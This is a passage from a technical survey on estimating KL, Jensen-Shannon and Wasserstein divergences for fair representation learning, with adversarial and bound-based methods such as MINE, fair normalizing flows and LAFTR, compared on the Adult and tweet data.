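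Both estimators degrade in high dimension because even the nearest neighbours are far away. If people are spread evenly over a cube, a smaller cube that contains 1% of them has sides 1% as long in one dimension, 56% as long in eight dimensions and 86% as long in thirty. Averaging over such a large region does not give the density at a point. The factor d also magnifies errors, so in thirty dimensions, overestimating every νᵢ by 10% adds 2.9 to the divergence. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) cites a 2015 result that a standard nearest-neighbour estimator of mutual information can need exponentially many samples.

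Another approach is to skip the densities and estimate their ratio. If a classifier trained on equal numbers of women and men gives a 60% probability that a vector belongs to a woman, the ratio there is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. This assumes that the classifier's probabilities are accurate, which is hardest to achieve where one group is almost absent, and those places contribute most to KL divergence. (A classifier can estimate Jensen-Shannon divergence too, which is the subject of the next section.)

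### Lower bounds and the ln n limit

Many neural estimators use a formula by Donsker and Varadhan. For every bounded function f,

KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) ≥ E₀[f(Z)] − ln E₁[e^f(Z)]

with equality when f is the logarithm of p₀/p₁. One replaces the averages with sample averages and trains a network f to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE) works this way.

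The second average is the weak point because very rare points with a large f can dominate it. An event with probability 1/n under P₁ has at least a 1 in 4 chance of never appearing among n samples, in which case the data don't reflect its effect on the average.

McAllester and Stratos proved that no cleverer formula avoids this. Suppose a method takes n samples from P₁ and returns a number that, whatever the distributions are, lies below KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) with probability at least 1 − δ. Then with probability at least 1 − 4δ that number is at most ln n, even if the method knows P₀ exactly. The proof replaces P₁ with a mixture that has weight 1/n on P₀ and the rest on P₁:

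1. The mixture's density is at least p₀/n everywhere, so KL divergence from P₀ to the mixture is at most ln n. On samples from the mixture, the method must therefore return at most ln n with probability 1 − δ.
2. With probability at least ¼, all n samples drawn from the mixture come from its P₁ part. They are then distributed exactly like samples from P₁.
3. Within that quarter of cases, the method can exceed ln n at most 4δ of the time. The same limit therefore holds when the samples really do come from P₁.

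*Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the limit for the usual case of n samples from each distribution. For n = 45,222, the limit is 10.7. The two groups at θ = 1 and s = 0.1 have a divergence of 50, and certifying a divergence that large would take about e⁵⁰ (5 × 10²¹) samples.

McAllester and Stratos also tested estimators on 128-dimensional Gaussian variables whose exact mutual information (a KL divergence) they knew. Every training step used 128 samples, and ln 128 is 4.85.

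| Estimator | True value 4.13 | True value 18.41 | True value 106.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donsker-Varadhan | 2.72 | 10.27 | 61.96 |
| MINE | 2.57 | 9.38 | 34.56 |
| Contrastive | 2.73 | 4.82 | 4.85 |
| Difference of entropies | 4.19 | 18.38 | 104.18 |

The contrastive estimator scores how well a network picks a variable's true partner out of a list, and its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the list's length. The first two estimators exceed 4.85 because they aren't guaranteed to stay below the true value. Their results also look better than they should, because McAllester and Stratos tuned each one to land near the known answer, and they found both highly unstable. The last estimator fits density models and subtracts one fitted entropy from another. It is by far the most accurate here, but it had the advantage of using the correct model, a Gaussian, and its result is neither an upper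 nor a lower bound.

A data owner can't show from samples alone that the KL divergence is small. If one woman in a billion has a representation that no man has, KL(P₀ ‖ P₁) is infinite, where P₀ is the distribution for women and P₁ the distribution for men, and no realistic sample would reveal it. Any finite upper bound therefore depends on an assumption about the distributions, such as that the representations contain a known amount of noise.

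### Why the direction of the bound matters

Training makes the problem with lower bounds worse. An encoder trained to minimise a lower bound can do so by bringing the groups together, or by making them differ in ways that the estimator misses. Suppose f in the Donsker-Varadhan formula can only be linear, and the encoder gives both groups Gaussian distributions with mean 0, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with standard deviation 2. The best linear f gives a lower bound of exactly 0. The true divergence from the narrow group to the wide one is 0.32, and a head that accepts everyone within 1.36 of the mean gives the two groups acceptance rates that differ by 0.32.

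*Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020) trains an encoder to minimise a neural estimate of the information its representation contains about S. The paper presents this as an advantage over adversarial training, because the estimator doesn't compete with the encoder and can train to convergence at every step. That helps, but the converged value is still a maximum over the functions that one network can represent, so the representation can contain information about S that the network doesn't detect.

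An upper bound avoids this problem because the true divergence can't exceed it. The encoder can lower the bound either by reducing the divergence or by making the bound tighter. Gong, Usman and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Practical Non-Adversarial Distribution Matching*, point out that the bound remains valid even when the auxiliary models behind it are weak. A weak model makes the bound loose, and the encoder may then discard more useful information than necessary. This reduces accuracy, whereas a poor lower bound reduces fairness. The guarantee applies only to true averages, so an average over a training set can still fall below the true divergence.

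### Invertible encoders

Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, use encoders whose output density one can compute exactly. A normalizing flow is an invertible network with a tractable formula for how much it stretches space at each point. If x is the input that the flow maps to z, then

ln p(z) = ln p(x) + ln | det ∂x/∂z |

In one dimension, a map that doubles all distances halves the density.

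Using a single flow for everyone wouldn't make the groups harder to tell apart, because it multiplies both groups' densities at a point by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Group-Shared Representations with Normalizing Flows*, likewise note that an invertible map can't remove information about the sensitive attribute. Balunović and colleagues therefore train one flow per group. In their illustration, group 0 forms clusters at (−3, 3) and (3, 3), group 1 forms clusters at (−3, −3) and (3, −3), and the label is positive when both coordinates have the same sign. Leaving group 0 unchanged and flipping both signs in group 1 makes the groups coincide, and the first coordinate still predicts the label almost perfectly.

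Training works as follows:

1. Estimate the density of the original attributes in each group.
2. Draw a batch from each group and encode it with that group's flow.
3. For each encoded woman, compute ln p₀(z) − ln p₁(z), where p₁(z) comes from running the men's flow backwards from z and evaluating the men's density there. Do the reverse for each man. The two averages estimate KL divergence in both directions.
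4. Add their sum, with weight γ, to the task loss, with weight 1 − γ, and update the flows and the head.

By Pinsker's inequality, the squared total variation is at most a quarter of that sum. After training, one can estimate total variation itself, because the best adversary guesses the group with the higher density at z. By their formula, about 21,850 samples per group are enough to bound the true value to within 0.02 of the estimate with 95% confidence.

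This bound holds for the estimated densities of the original attributes. If each estimate is off by 0.02 in total variation, the true distance between the groups can be 0.04 larger. Balunović and colleagues say that computing this error is often intractable, so they checked in practice that trained adversaries stayed below the bound.

On the Adult data, they compared their method with three adversarial ones, including that of Madras and colleagues. They attacked each adversarial representation first with the kind of adversary used in its training, and then with a larger network or extra preprocessing.

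| Method | Income accuracy | Training adversary | Stronger adversary | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Forgetting | 85.99% | 66.68% | 74.50% | none |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 85.90% | 50.00% | 85.18% | none |
| Madras and colleagues | 86.09% | 72.05% | 84.58% | none |
| Fair Normalizing Flows | 84.43% | not applicable | 59.56% | 61.12% |

MaxEnt-ARL appeared perfectly fair when tested with its own adversary, but a different adversary recovered gender with 85% accuracy. The flows lost about 1.5 percentage points of income accuracy in exchange for a bound on the accuracy of every adversary. That bound, 61.12%, corresponds to a total variation of 0.22, so a classifier trained on the representation could still have a sizeable gap between groups. On the Health data, a set of medical records with age above or below 60 as the sensitive attribute, the flow method reduced one classifier's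 gap from 0.39 to 0.08 and its accuracy by 3.9%.

Requiring densities also has drawbacks. Balunović and colleagues dropped attributes to make the densities easier to estimate, and this reduced accuracy on Health from 80.1% to 76.1% before any fairness training. A flow's output must have as many coordinates as its input, and encoding a person requires knowing that person's group. Computing time is modest, at about 30 seconds per pass through the Health data on one graphics card, or 40 minutes for all 80 passes.

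### Upper bounds on the information about S

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, need no density for the original data. Their encoder outputs a Gaussian q(z|x) for each person, so the density of Z given X is known by construction. They bound the mutual information I(Z; S), which is a Jensen-Shannon divergence weighted by group size. Because the encoder sees only X,

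I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)

In words, the information about the group is everything Z reveals about a person, minus what it reveals beyond the group. A decoder that receives both Z and S can measure the second part. Since no decoder beats the best possible one,

I(Z; S) ≤ E[ KL( q(z|X) ‖ q(z) ) ] + E[ −ln p(X | Z, S) ] − H(X | S)

where q(z) is the average of all the people's Gaussians, p is the decoder and H(X | S) is the uncertainty about a person's attributes once the group is known. The first term penalises everything that Z contains, and the second rewards Z for helping the decoder. Since the decoder already has S, information about the group earns no reward and only adds to the penalty.

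Each training step encodes a batch, adds the noise, decodes with S attached and minimises the first two terms together with the task loss. The average q(z) is hard to handle, so Moyer and colleagues replace the first term with KL divergences between pairs of people. Each divergence has a closed formula, which equals the θ²/(2s²) from above when the noise is equal. A batch of 128 people requires 16,384 pairs, but matrix operations compute them quickly. Unlike the flows, the encoder doesn't need S after training.

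On Adult, an adversary predicted gender from this representation with 77.6% accuracy, compared with 88.2% for the method of Louizos and colleagues. Income accuracy was 84.2% for both. Always guessing the more common gender gives 67.5%, so the representation still contained a good deal of information about gender.

In *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018) minimise reconstruction error subject to limits on two estimates of I(Z; S). The first is a guaranteed upper bound, but it also limits the useful information that Z carries about a person within a group. The second allows a more expressive representation and is often closer to the true value, but it brings back adversarial training and is an upper bound only if the adversary is optimal.

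Gupta and colleagues replace the decoder with a contrastive score. For each person in the batch, a network scores how well the person's attributes match their own representation compared with the representations of others in the same group. Training rewards the encoder for a high score and penalizes it for the distance of each person's Gaussian from a standard normal. This avoids both reconstructing the data and comparing every pair of Gaussians. However, the score can't exceed the logarithm of the number of representations compared, which is 4.85 for 128 representations. If the penalty is 10, the bound on I(Z; S) stays above 5 even when the representation is perfectly fair, so training can push the encoder to discard useful information.

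Gong, Usman and colleagues trained the same encoder on the Adult dataset with each matching loss alone, then used a support vector machine to predict gender from the encoder's output. The classifier was 99.7% accurate with Moyer and colleagues' loss, 83.3% with Gupta and colleagues' loss and 81.8% with Gong, Usman and colleagues' own. Gender can therefore remain easy to recover under a guaranteed upper bound if the bound stays high.

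### A density model shared by both groups

Cho, Gong and Inouye (2022), in *Cooperative Distribution Alignment via JSD Upper Bound*, fit one density model Q to both groups at once. Jensen-Shannon divergence equals the entropy of the even mixture M minus the groups' average entropy, where entropy H is the average of −ln p(z). Replacing the true density of M with any model Q can only raise the first part, so

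JS(P₀, P₁) ≤ E_M[ −ln Q(Z) ] − ½ H(P₀) − ½ H(P₁)

The excess is KL(M ‖ Q). With one invertible encoder per group, each group's entropy is the constant entropy of its original data plus the average logarithm of the factor by which the encoder stretches volume. Training alternates between fitting Q to the representations of both groups and updating the encoders so that their outputs have high density under Q without merely compressing the space. Both steps lower the same objective, unlike in adversarial training.

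For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres 1 apart, a single Gaussian Q gives a bound of 0.1116, and the true divergence is 0.1114. With centres 5 apart, the bound is looser, at 0.99 against a true value of 0.68. But its slope is 0.17, about seven times that of the true divergence, which has almost levelled off. Cho and colleagues conjecture that an imperfect Q helps training by providing this steeper slope, and warn that gradients could vanish if Q fits two separate groups very well. Their method beat earlier flow-based ones in alignment tests on four tabular data sets, but they reported no fairness results. The method avoids estimating the original densities but still requires invertible encoders.

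Gong, Usman and colleagues removed that requirement by using a noisy encoder and a decoder, much as Moyer and colleagues do. Their main change is to learn the shared density, for instance as a mixture of Gaussians. Earlier methods fixed it as a standard normal, which penalizes any other shape even when the groups already match. They also weight reconstruction more heavily so that the encoder doesn't match the groups by outputting pure noise. Another variant adds noise before evaluating the shared density, which helps when the groups start far apart.

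They put this loss in place of the adversary in the method of Madras and colleagues and trained both on Adult:

| Method and fairness weight | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, 1 | 83.5% | 0.252 |
| Upper bound, 10 | 79.7% | 0.058 |
| Upper bound, 50 | 76% | 0.0002 |
| Upper bound, 100 | 74% | 0 |
| Adversary, 0.1 | 83.8% | 0.21 |
| Adversary, 4 | 77% | 0.022 |
| Adversary, 1000 | 76.5% | 0.015 |

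Predicting a low income for everybody gives a gap of zero and is about 75% accurate, so the last two upper-bound rows are close to a useless classifier. Gong and colleagues stress that their loss can reach a gap of zero and the adversary can't, but the row with weight 10 is more informative than those two.

The value of the loss can't serve as a certificate because it leaves out an unknown constant, the entropy of the original data. In these four runs the loss was between 308 and 333, although Jensen-Shannon divergence is at most about 0.69. The loss can rank two representations of the same data, and in these runs it fell along with the parity gap. Fair Normalizing Flows avoid the unknown constant only by estimating the original densities.

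### Learning only the gradient of the log density

A flexible density model is hard to train because its total probability must equal 1. Gong, Lim and Inouye (2025), in *Expressive Score-Based Priors for Distribution Matching with Geometry-Preserving Regularization*, avoid this constraint by noting that the encoder's update depends on Q only through its score, ∇ ln Q(z), which points towards regions of higher density. For a Gaussian centred at 0 with standard deviation s, the score at z is −z/s². Multiplying Q by a constant adds a constant to ln Q and leaves the score unchanged, so Q does not have to be normalised.

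A network can learn the score by removing noise. One adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to a representation z to get z̃, and trains the network to output (z − z̃)/σ², which points back to the original. Training then alternates:

1. Encode a batch, evaluate the score network at its smallest noise level and treat the result as a constant. Update the encoder and decoder with the shared-density loss, using this score in place of the gradient of ln Q.
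2. Hold the encoder and decoder fixed and update the score network several times, with noise levels from small to large.

The encoder can move its outputs to regions where the score network has not been trained. To limit this, Gong, Lim and Inouye normalise the encoder's outputs and add a weak Gaussian score that pulls stray points back. They also had to tune the scale of the initial weights.

On Adult, with eight coordinates, they report gaps near zero and higher accuracy at the same gap than the methods of Moyer et al., Gupta et al. and Madras et al., and the earlier shared-density method. Part of the gain comes not from the score but from an added penalty that preserves distances between people, which also improved the other methods they tried it on. An older score-based method that differentiates through the score network performed about equally well. With 256 coordinates, the new method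 used 60 megabytes of memory instead of 99, but with eight coordinates it saved less than one megabyte.

With this approach, the training loss has the right gradient with respect to the encoder, but its value is not an upper bound. The learned score also may not correspond to any actual density, in which case the encoder is no longer minimising a true upper bound. The data owner therefore has to check the finished representation by other means, such as training new adversaries on it, and those give only lower bounds.

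## Jensen-Shannon divergence and training against a classifier

Estimating KL divergence requires density models, noise or invertible encoders. Estimating Jensen-Shannon divergence does not, because an ordinary classifier that predicts S from Z estimates it. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) derives this for image generators, and the same derivation works for two groups of people.

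### The best classifier and its loss

Suppose the groups are equally large, and let c(z) be the probability of group 0 that the adversary gives to a person with representation z. Its cross-entropy loss is

loss(c) = −½ E₀[ln c(Z)] − ½ E₁[ln(1 − c(Z))]

An adversary that always answers ½ has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693. To find the best adversary, take each point z separately. It contributes −½ [p₀ ln c + p₁ ln(1 − c)] to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives p₀/c = p₁/(1 − c), so

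c*(z) = p₀(z) / (p₀(z) + p₁(z))

The even mixture M has density m = (p₀ + p₁)/2. Therefore ln c* = ln(p₀/m) − ln 2 and ln(1 − c*) = ln(p₁/m) − ln 2, and substituting both gives

loss(c*) = ln 2 − ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) − ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M) = ln 2 − JS(P₀, P₁)

Training against a classifier doesn't require a model of p₀ or p₁, but it assumes that the classifier is flexible enough, and trained well enough, to come close to c*.

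The earlier representation has three values, which occur with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20% for women and 40%, 30% and 30% for men. The best adversary predicts "woman" with probabilities 5/9, 1/2 and 2/5 for these values. Its loss is 0.685, barely below the 0.693 (ln 2) of random guessing, yet a head can have a gap of 0.10 on this representation. So a loss close to ln 2 is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks.

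The same result shows why the divergence equals the mutual information I(Z; S) when the groups are the same size. The uncertainty about S is ln 2 before anyone sees Z, and the best adversary's loss is the uncertainty that remains.

If the groups differ in size and the loss averages over everybody, the initial uncertainty H(S) is below ln 2. Subtracting the best loss from H(S) then gives the size-weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) states the general formula for this divergence. In the Adult data, where 67.5% of the people are men, H(S) is 0.631, so an adversary with a loss of 0.60 has found only 0.031 of mutual information. Subtracting the loss from ln 2 would incorrectly give 0.093. Giving each group a total weight of ½ in the loss restores the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence.

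### What a loss of 0.60 proves

No adversary has a lower loss than c*, so for equal groups

JS(P₀, P₁) ≥ ln 2 − loss(c)

A loss of 0.60 shows that the divergence is at least 0.093. It also gives a minimum for total variation. Let t(z) = |p₀ − p₁| / (p₀ + p₁), which is 0 where the densities agree and 1 where only one group is present. Each point contributes to the divergence an amount that depends only on t. This amount is a convex function that rises from 0 at t = 0 to ln 2 at t = 1, so it never exceeds t · ln 2. The average of t over M is exactly the total variation. Therefore

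JS(P₀, P₁) ≤ ln 2 · TV(P₀, P₁)

and total variation is at least 0.093/0.693 = 0.13. Some head must have a gap of at least 0.13.

The adversary's loss sets no upper limit on Jensen-Shannon divergence or total variation. Suppose the groups don't overlap at all, but a badly trained adversary assigns everyone's true group a probability of only 55%. Its loss is −ln 0.55, again about 0.60, although Jensen-Shannon divergence is ln 2 and total variation is 1. Here the adversary's accuracy is more informative than its loss, because guessing the group it rates more likely is right every time. One should therefore measure both, using people whose data did not train the adversary. A network that has memorised its training sample can have a very low loss on that sample even if the groups are identical.

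### The alternating algorithm

Since a lower loss for the adversary means a larger divergence, the encoder should raise that loss:

minimise over h and f:  L(f ∘ h) − λ · loss(c), where c minimises loss(c)

Training the adversary to completion after every change in the encoder would be very slow, and Goodfellow and colleagues add that on a finite data set it would overfit. The usual algorithm alternates instead:

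1. Draw a batch of people and encode it.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and take k gradient steps that lower the adversary's loss.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and take one gradient step on the encoder and the head, lowering the task loss minus λ times the adversary's loss.
4. Repeat with a new batch.

If the adversary is optimal, step 3 follows the true gradient of Jensen-Shannon divergence, even though it holds the adversary fixed and the best adversary changes with the encoder. This is because, at the minimum of the adversary's loss, a small change in the adversary has no first-order effect on that loss.

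With any other adversary, the encoder lowers

ln 2 − loss(c) = JS(P₀, P₁) − E_M[ KL( c*(Z) ‖ c(Z) ) ]

where the last term is the average KL divergence between the ideal probabilities and the adversary's. As with other lower bounds, the encoder can reduce this without bringing the groups together, here by making the adversary more wrong. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) makes this point about text generators and concludes that nothing guarantees a step in the right direction unless the adversary is close to optimal.

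The choice of k is a compromise. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1 because it required the least computation, Park and colleagues used 2, and Kim and colleagues mention 5. Edwards and Storkey updated the adversary on one batch and the other networks on the next. They call this method a heuristic with no convergence guarantee, though the minimax solution is a fixed point of it. Their adversary minimises ordinary cross-entropy over the whole batch, so when it is optimal, their penalty equals the mutual information I(Z; S) up to a constant.

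### What LAFTR optimises

Madras and colleagues call their method LAFTR (Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations). Later papers disagree about its dissimilarity measure. Park and colleagues call the measure KL divergence in one place and Jensen-Shannon divergence in another, while Kim and colleagues say LAFTR uses an L1 loss (the absolute error).

The original paper settles the question. Madras and colleagues average the adversary's absolute error within each group and subtract both averages from 1. In the notation used here, the adversary maximises

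1 − E₀[1 − c(Z)] − E₁[c(Z)] = E₀[c(Z)] − E₁[c(Z)]

The maximum over all functions c with values between 0 and 1 is total variation. LAFTR therefore minimises an estimate of total variation, and "L1 loss" correctly describes how it does so. The estimate is a lower bound because c is restricted to a small network, which had one hidden layer of eight units for the Adult data.

Madras and colleagues chose this loss partly because of unequal groups. In their example, Z is 0 or 1 and 95% of the people are in group 0:

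| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| Z = 1 | 3% | 2% |

An adversary trained with cross-entropy gives group 1 a probability of 3% when Z = 0 and 40% when Z = 1. Both are below one half, so it always predicts group 0, and its predictions show no difference between the groups. With the group-averaged loss, the adversary predicts group 1 whenever Z = 1, and its predictions show a total variation of 0.368 between the groups.

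The example is a good argument against pooling unequal groups, but a weaker one against cross-entropy. If each group has a total weight of ½, the best cross-entropy adversary gives group 1 a probability of 93% when Z = 1, and its guesses also reveal the full 0.368.

Absolute error also has a drawback, which is that its gradient is very small when the adversary is confidently wrong. If the adversary gives a probability of 1% to a person's true group, then with the usual sigmoid output the gradient on the network's final score is 0.99 for cross-entropy but only 0.0099 for absolute error. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that absolute error can be hard to optimise. When they tried both losses on Adult, their absolute-error loss gave better accuracy at small parity gaps, but its advantage was uneven elsewhere, which they attribute to the instability of adversarial training.

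LAFTR also gives the adversary the representation itself. An adversary that is given only one head's predictions can measure only that head's gap. In the paper's tests on health-insurance records, a freshly trained network predicted from the representation whether a patient was older than 70. Its accuracy was 78.7% when the encoder had trained against such a restricted adversary and 76.1% with LAFTR. Always guessing the larger group would give about 74%.

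### When the adversary is too good

Edwards and Storkey identified the central difficulty in 2015, which is that an adversary gives the encoder weak gradients if it is too competent and uninformative ones if it is too incompetent. The two-point example shows both problems. Group 0 is at 0, group 1 is at 1, and the adversary gives a person at z the probability 1/(1 + e^(−a(z − ½))) of belonging to group 1. Training the adversary increases its steepness a without limit, because a steeper curve always separates the two points better. The third column of the table shows how strongly the adversary's loss pulls each person towards the other group.

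| Steepness a | Adversary's loss | Pull on each person | Pull with swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.378 | 0.622 |
| 2.5 | 0.252 | 0.557 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.067 | 9.93 |
| 20 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | 20.0 |

An untrained adversary exerts no pull. A moderately trained one exerts the strongest, and further training makes the pull vanish.

*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that this happens in general. If two distributions have supports that don't touch, some smooth classifier separates them perfectly and is flat on both supports. The same holds, except on a negligible set of points, if the supports are lower-dimensional surfaces that merely cross, like two curves in a plane. The paper also proves that if a classifier is within ε of the perfect one in both value and slope, the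 gradient it passes on is at most M · ε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the parameters move the outputs. At ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1% of M.

They trained an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 epochs, froze it and trained a new adversary. The adversary sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 steps. After 4,000 steps, the gradient had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

This problem is less likely with encoders of personal data than with image generators. If a woman and a man have the same recorded attributes, an encoder that doesn't receive S gives them the same representation, so the groups often overlap from the start. The risk is greater when the encoder takes S as an input, as LAFTR's did, or when X nearly determines S, as it may when X is a photograph.

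LAFTR's loss has a further problem even when the groups overlap. The adversary that attains total variation is a step function, which is flat except at the jump, so it gives no gradient at the sampled people's representations. The method therefore depends on a network that only approximates the step.

A common fix is to train the encoder to make the adversary give the wrong answer, which amounts to swapping the labels in the encoder's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this for generators. The last column of the table shows that the gradient no longer vanishes but grows with the steepness a, so a well-trained adversary can move the encoder far past its target. Arjovsky and Bottou found that the gradients of image generators became larger and noisier as the adversary improved, and that the updates made the images worse. They also showed that, with an optimal adversary, the gradient of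 this loss is that of a KL divergence minus twice the Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the subtracted term pushes the distributions apart.

Another objection to swapped labels for fair representations is that an adversary that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, because a vendor can reverse its answers.

Arjovsky and Bottou preferred to add noise to the adversary's inputs. In the two-point example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the distance between the groups lowers Jensen-Shannon divergence from 0.693 to 0.11 and restores a nonzero slope. The encoder's gradient must also pass through the noisy vectors, because otherwise the encoder can exploit the adversary's errors at points that almost never appear in the adversary's training data. One can then reduce the noise gradually. As with KL divergence, any guarantee applies only to the noisy vectors.

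Edwards and Storkey tried a simpler remedy. They stopped updating the adversary while its accuracy was above a threshold, such as 90%, and stopped updating the encoder while it was below a lower one, such as 60%. This sometimes improved results, but it also limits the adversary's training, which makes the opposite failure more likely.

### When the adversary is too weak

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested how much demographic information remains in a representation when the adversary appears unable to predict it. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user, while training an adversary to predict the author's race, gender or age. Each attribute had two equally common values, so random guessing would be 50% accurate, and the adversary's accuracy stayed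 close to that.

They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, on its output, with the same architecture and tweets as the adversary. The last column of the table shows the gap for a head that copies the attacker's guesses, calculated from the attacker's accuracy after adversarial training.

| Task | Attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, adversary in training | Gap |
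|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 0.12 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 0.26 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.17 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.15 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the information about race from the sentiment encoder, measured by the attacker's accuracy above chance, but hardly any of the information about gender. On new tweets, the attacker's accuracy for race and sentiment rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. The race labels came from a model that used the author's location and choice of words, so they were unusually easy to predict from text. Annotators took the gender and age labels from users' profiles, so that caveat doesn't apply to them.

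The attacker probably did better because it could train on a fixed encoder, while the adversary had to follow one that kept changing. A larger network can't explain the advantage. Attackers also succeeded on the tweets the encoder had trained on, so Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the possibility that it had removed the attribute only from those tweets. Rarer words appeared in the tweets that attackers classified consistently, and the researchers suggest that these words got too few updates in training to lose their association with one group.

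Stronger adversaries helped only in some cases. Adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units reduced leakage for gender and age, but not for race in the sentiment task. When the adversary's weight was raised to 5, the sentiment classifier did no better than chance. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy for race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the main task did not train. When 80% of the tweets with one sentiment came from one racial group, the attacker predicted race with 60.6% accuracy from representations trained against the standard adversary, and with up to 69.4% accuracy from those trained against larger ones.

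The same weakness appears with tabular data. Balunović and colleagues used stronger adversaries to show it for LAFTR on the Adult dataset. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) proposes a more stable training procedure but still warns that a strong adversary may recover information that a weak one missed.

These figures come from fairly small networks and are several years old, so they can't show how much a current encoder leaks. But researchers still use the method in much the same form. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) trained LAFTR models on law-school data, with race or gender as the sensitive attribute and an adversary with a single hidden layer of 64 units. Here too, it is unclear what a stronger adversary would find.

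A data owner should therefore freeze the finished encoder, train several attackers of different kinds on it and test them on new people. If the groups differ in size, the test should use balanced accuracy. In Madras and colleagues' example with Z = 0 or 1, always guessing group 0 is 95% accurate and guessing from Z is 94% accurate, so by ordinary accuracy Z appears to reveal nothing. The balanced accuracy of guessing from Z is 68%, which corresponds to the gap of 0.368. Even if every attacker fails, a guarantee requires an upper bound on the divergence.

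### A kernel estimate without an adversary

Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo (2023), in *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, avoid the contest between two networks by using a kernel, as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does. They take the entropy formula for Jensen-Shannon divergence, the mixture's entropy minus the groups' average entropy, and replace each entropy with one computed from similarities:

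1. For n people, fill an n × n matrix with the similarity of every pair, using a kernel that gives each person a similarity of 1 to themselves, and divide the matrix by n.
2. Compute the matrix's eigenvalues. They are never negative and they sum to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities and take their entropy, −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ.
3. Do this for the women, for the men and for everyone together. Subtract the average of the two groups' entropies, weighted by group size, from the entropy for everyone.

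If all n people have the same representation, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. If nobody resembles anybody else, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the entropy is ln n.

For the two points at distance θ, with a Gaussian kernel of width 1, each group's entropy is zero and the matrix for both groups combined has eigenvalues (1 ± e^(−θ²/2))/2. The measure is 0.224 at θ = 0.5 and 0.684 at θ = 2, while the true Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.693 at both distances. The measure therefore gives the encoder a usable gradient, which is 0.61 at θ = 0.5. But the gradient falls to 0.04 at θ = 2 and almost to zero at θ = 5, so it still vanishes if the kernel is too narrow.

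Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo proved that their measure never exceeds true Jensen-Shannon divergence, so a small value guarantees little about later heads. The measure is only about 0.000015 for the earlier groups at 0.499 and 0.501, even though a cut-off separates them completely.

The estimate from a sample has the opposite bias. With a very narrow kernel, everyone in a sample of 64 women and 64 men has almost no similarity to anyone else. The entropy is ln 128 for the whole sample and ln 64 for each group, so the estimate is ln 2 even if the groups have identical distributions. To correct this, the researchers replace the logarithm in the entropy with the first few terms of a power series, or describe each person with a limited number of random features. With only one term of the series, the estimate is a quarter of the squared MMD computed with the square of the original kernel. The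 measure therefore extends MMD by using more of the similarity matrix.

Computing the eigenvalues takes time proportional to the cube of the number of people, which is manageable for a training batch but not for the whole Adult data set. The power series avoids that computation. In a test with 512 samples from each of two distributions with a known divergence, the corrected versions followed the true value with less variance than neural estimators such as MINE. Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo also applied the measure to domain adaptation. Domain adaptation also aligns two distributions, but its aim is to transfer a model between data sources, and a little leftover information about the source does no harm.

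## Wasserstein distance and the cost of moving one group onto the other

Unlike Jensen-Shannon divergence, Wasserstein distance falls as the groups move closer together even when they share no points, so it still gives the encoder a gradient.

### Two definitions of the same distance

A transport plan γ specifies how much probability to move from each point to each other point. It must use up all of P₀ and produce all of P₁. The distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

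W(P₀, P₁) = min over γ of E_γ‖Z₀ − Z₁‖

For a sample of n women and m men, a plan is an n × m table of nonnegative numbers γᵢⱼ in which each row sums to 1/n and each column to 1/m. The cost Σ γᵢⱼ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖ is linear in the entries, so a linear program can find the minimum without a density. The optimal plan also determines the encoder's gradient, which pulls each woman's representation straight towards those of the men the plan pairs her with, and theirs towards hers.

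If the representation is a single number, sorting replaces the linear program. Suppose three women have the values 1, 3 and 6 and three men have 2, 3 and 10. Pairing them by rank costs 1, 0 and 4, so the distance is 5/3. Pairing 1 with 10 and 6 with 2 would raise the average to 13/3. For groups of unequal size one compares quantiles instead, using the formula in Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*:

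W(P₀, P₁) = ∫₀¹ | Q₀(u) − Q₁(u) | du

where a share u of group s lies below the value Q_s(u).

The other definition, which makes the distance an integral probability metric (IPM), has no plan in it:

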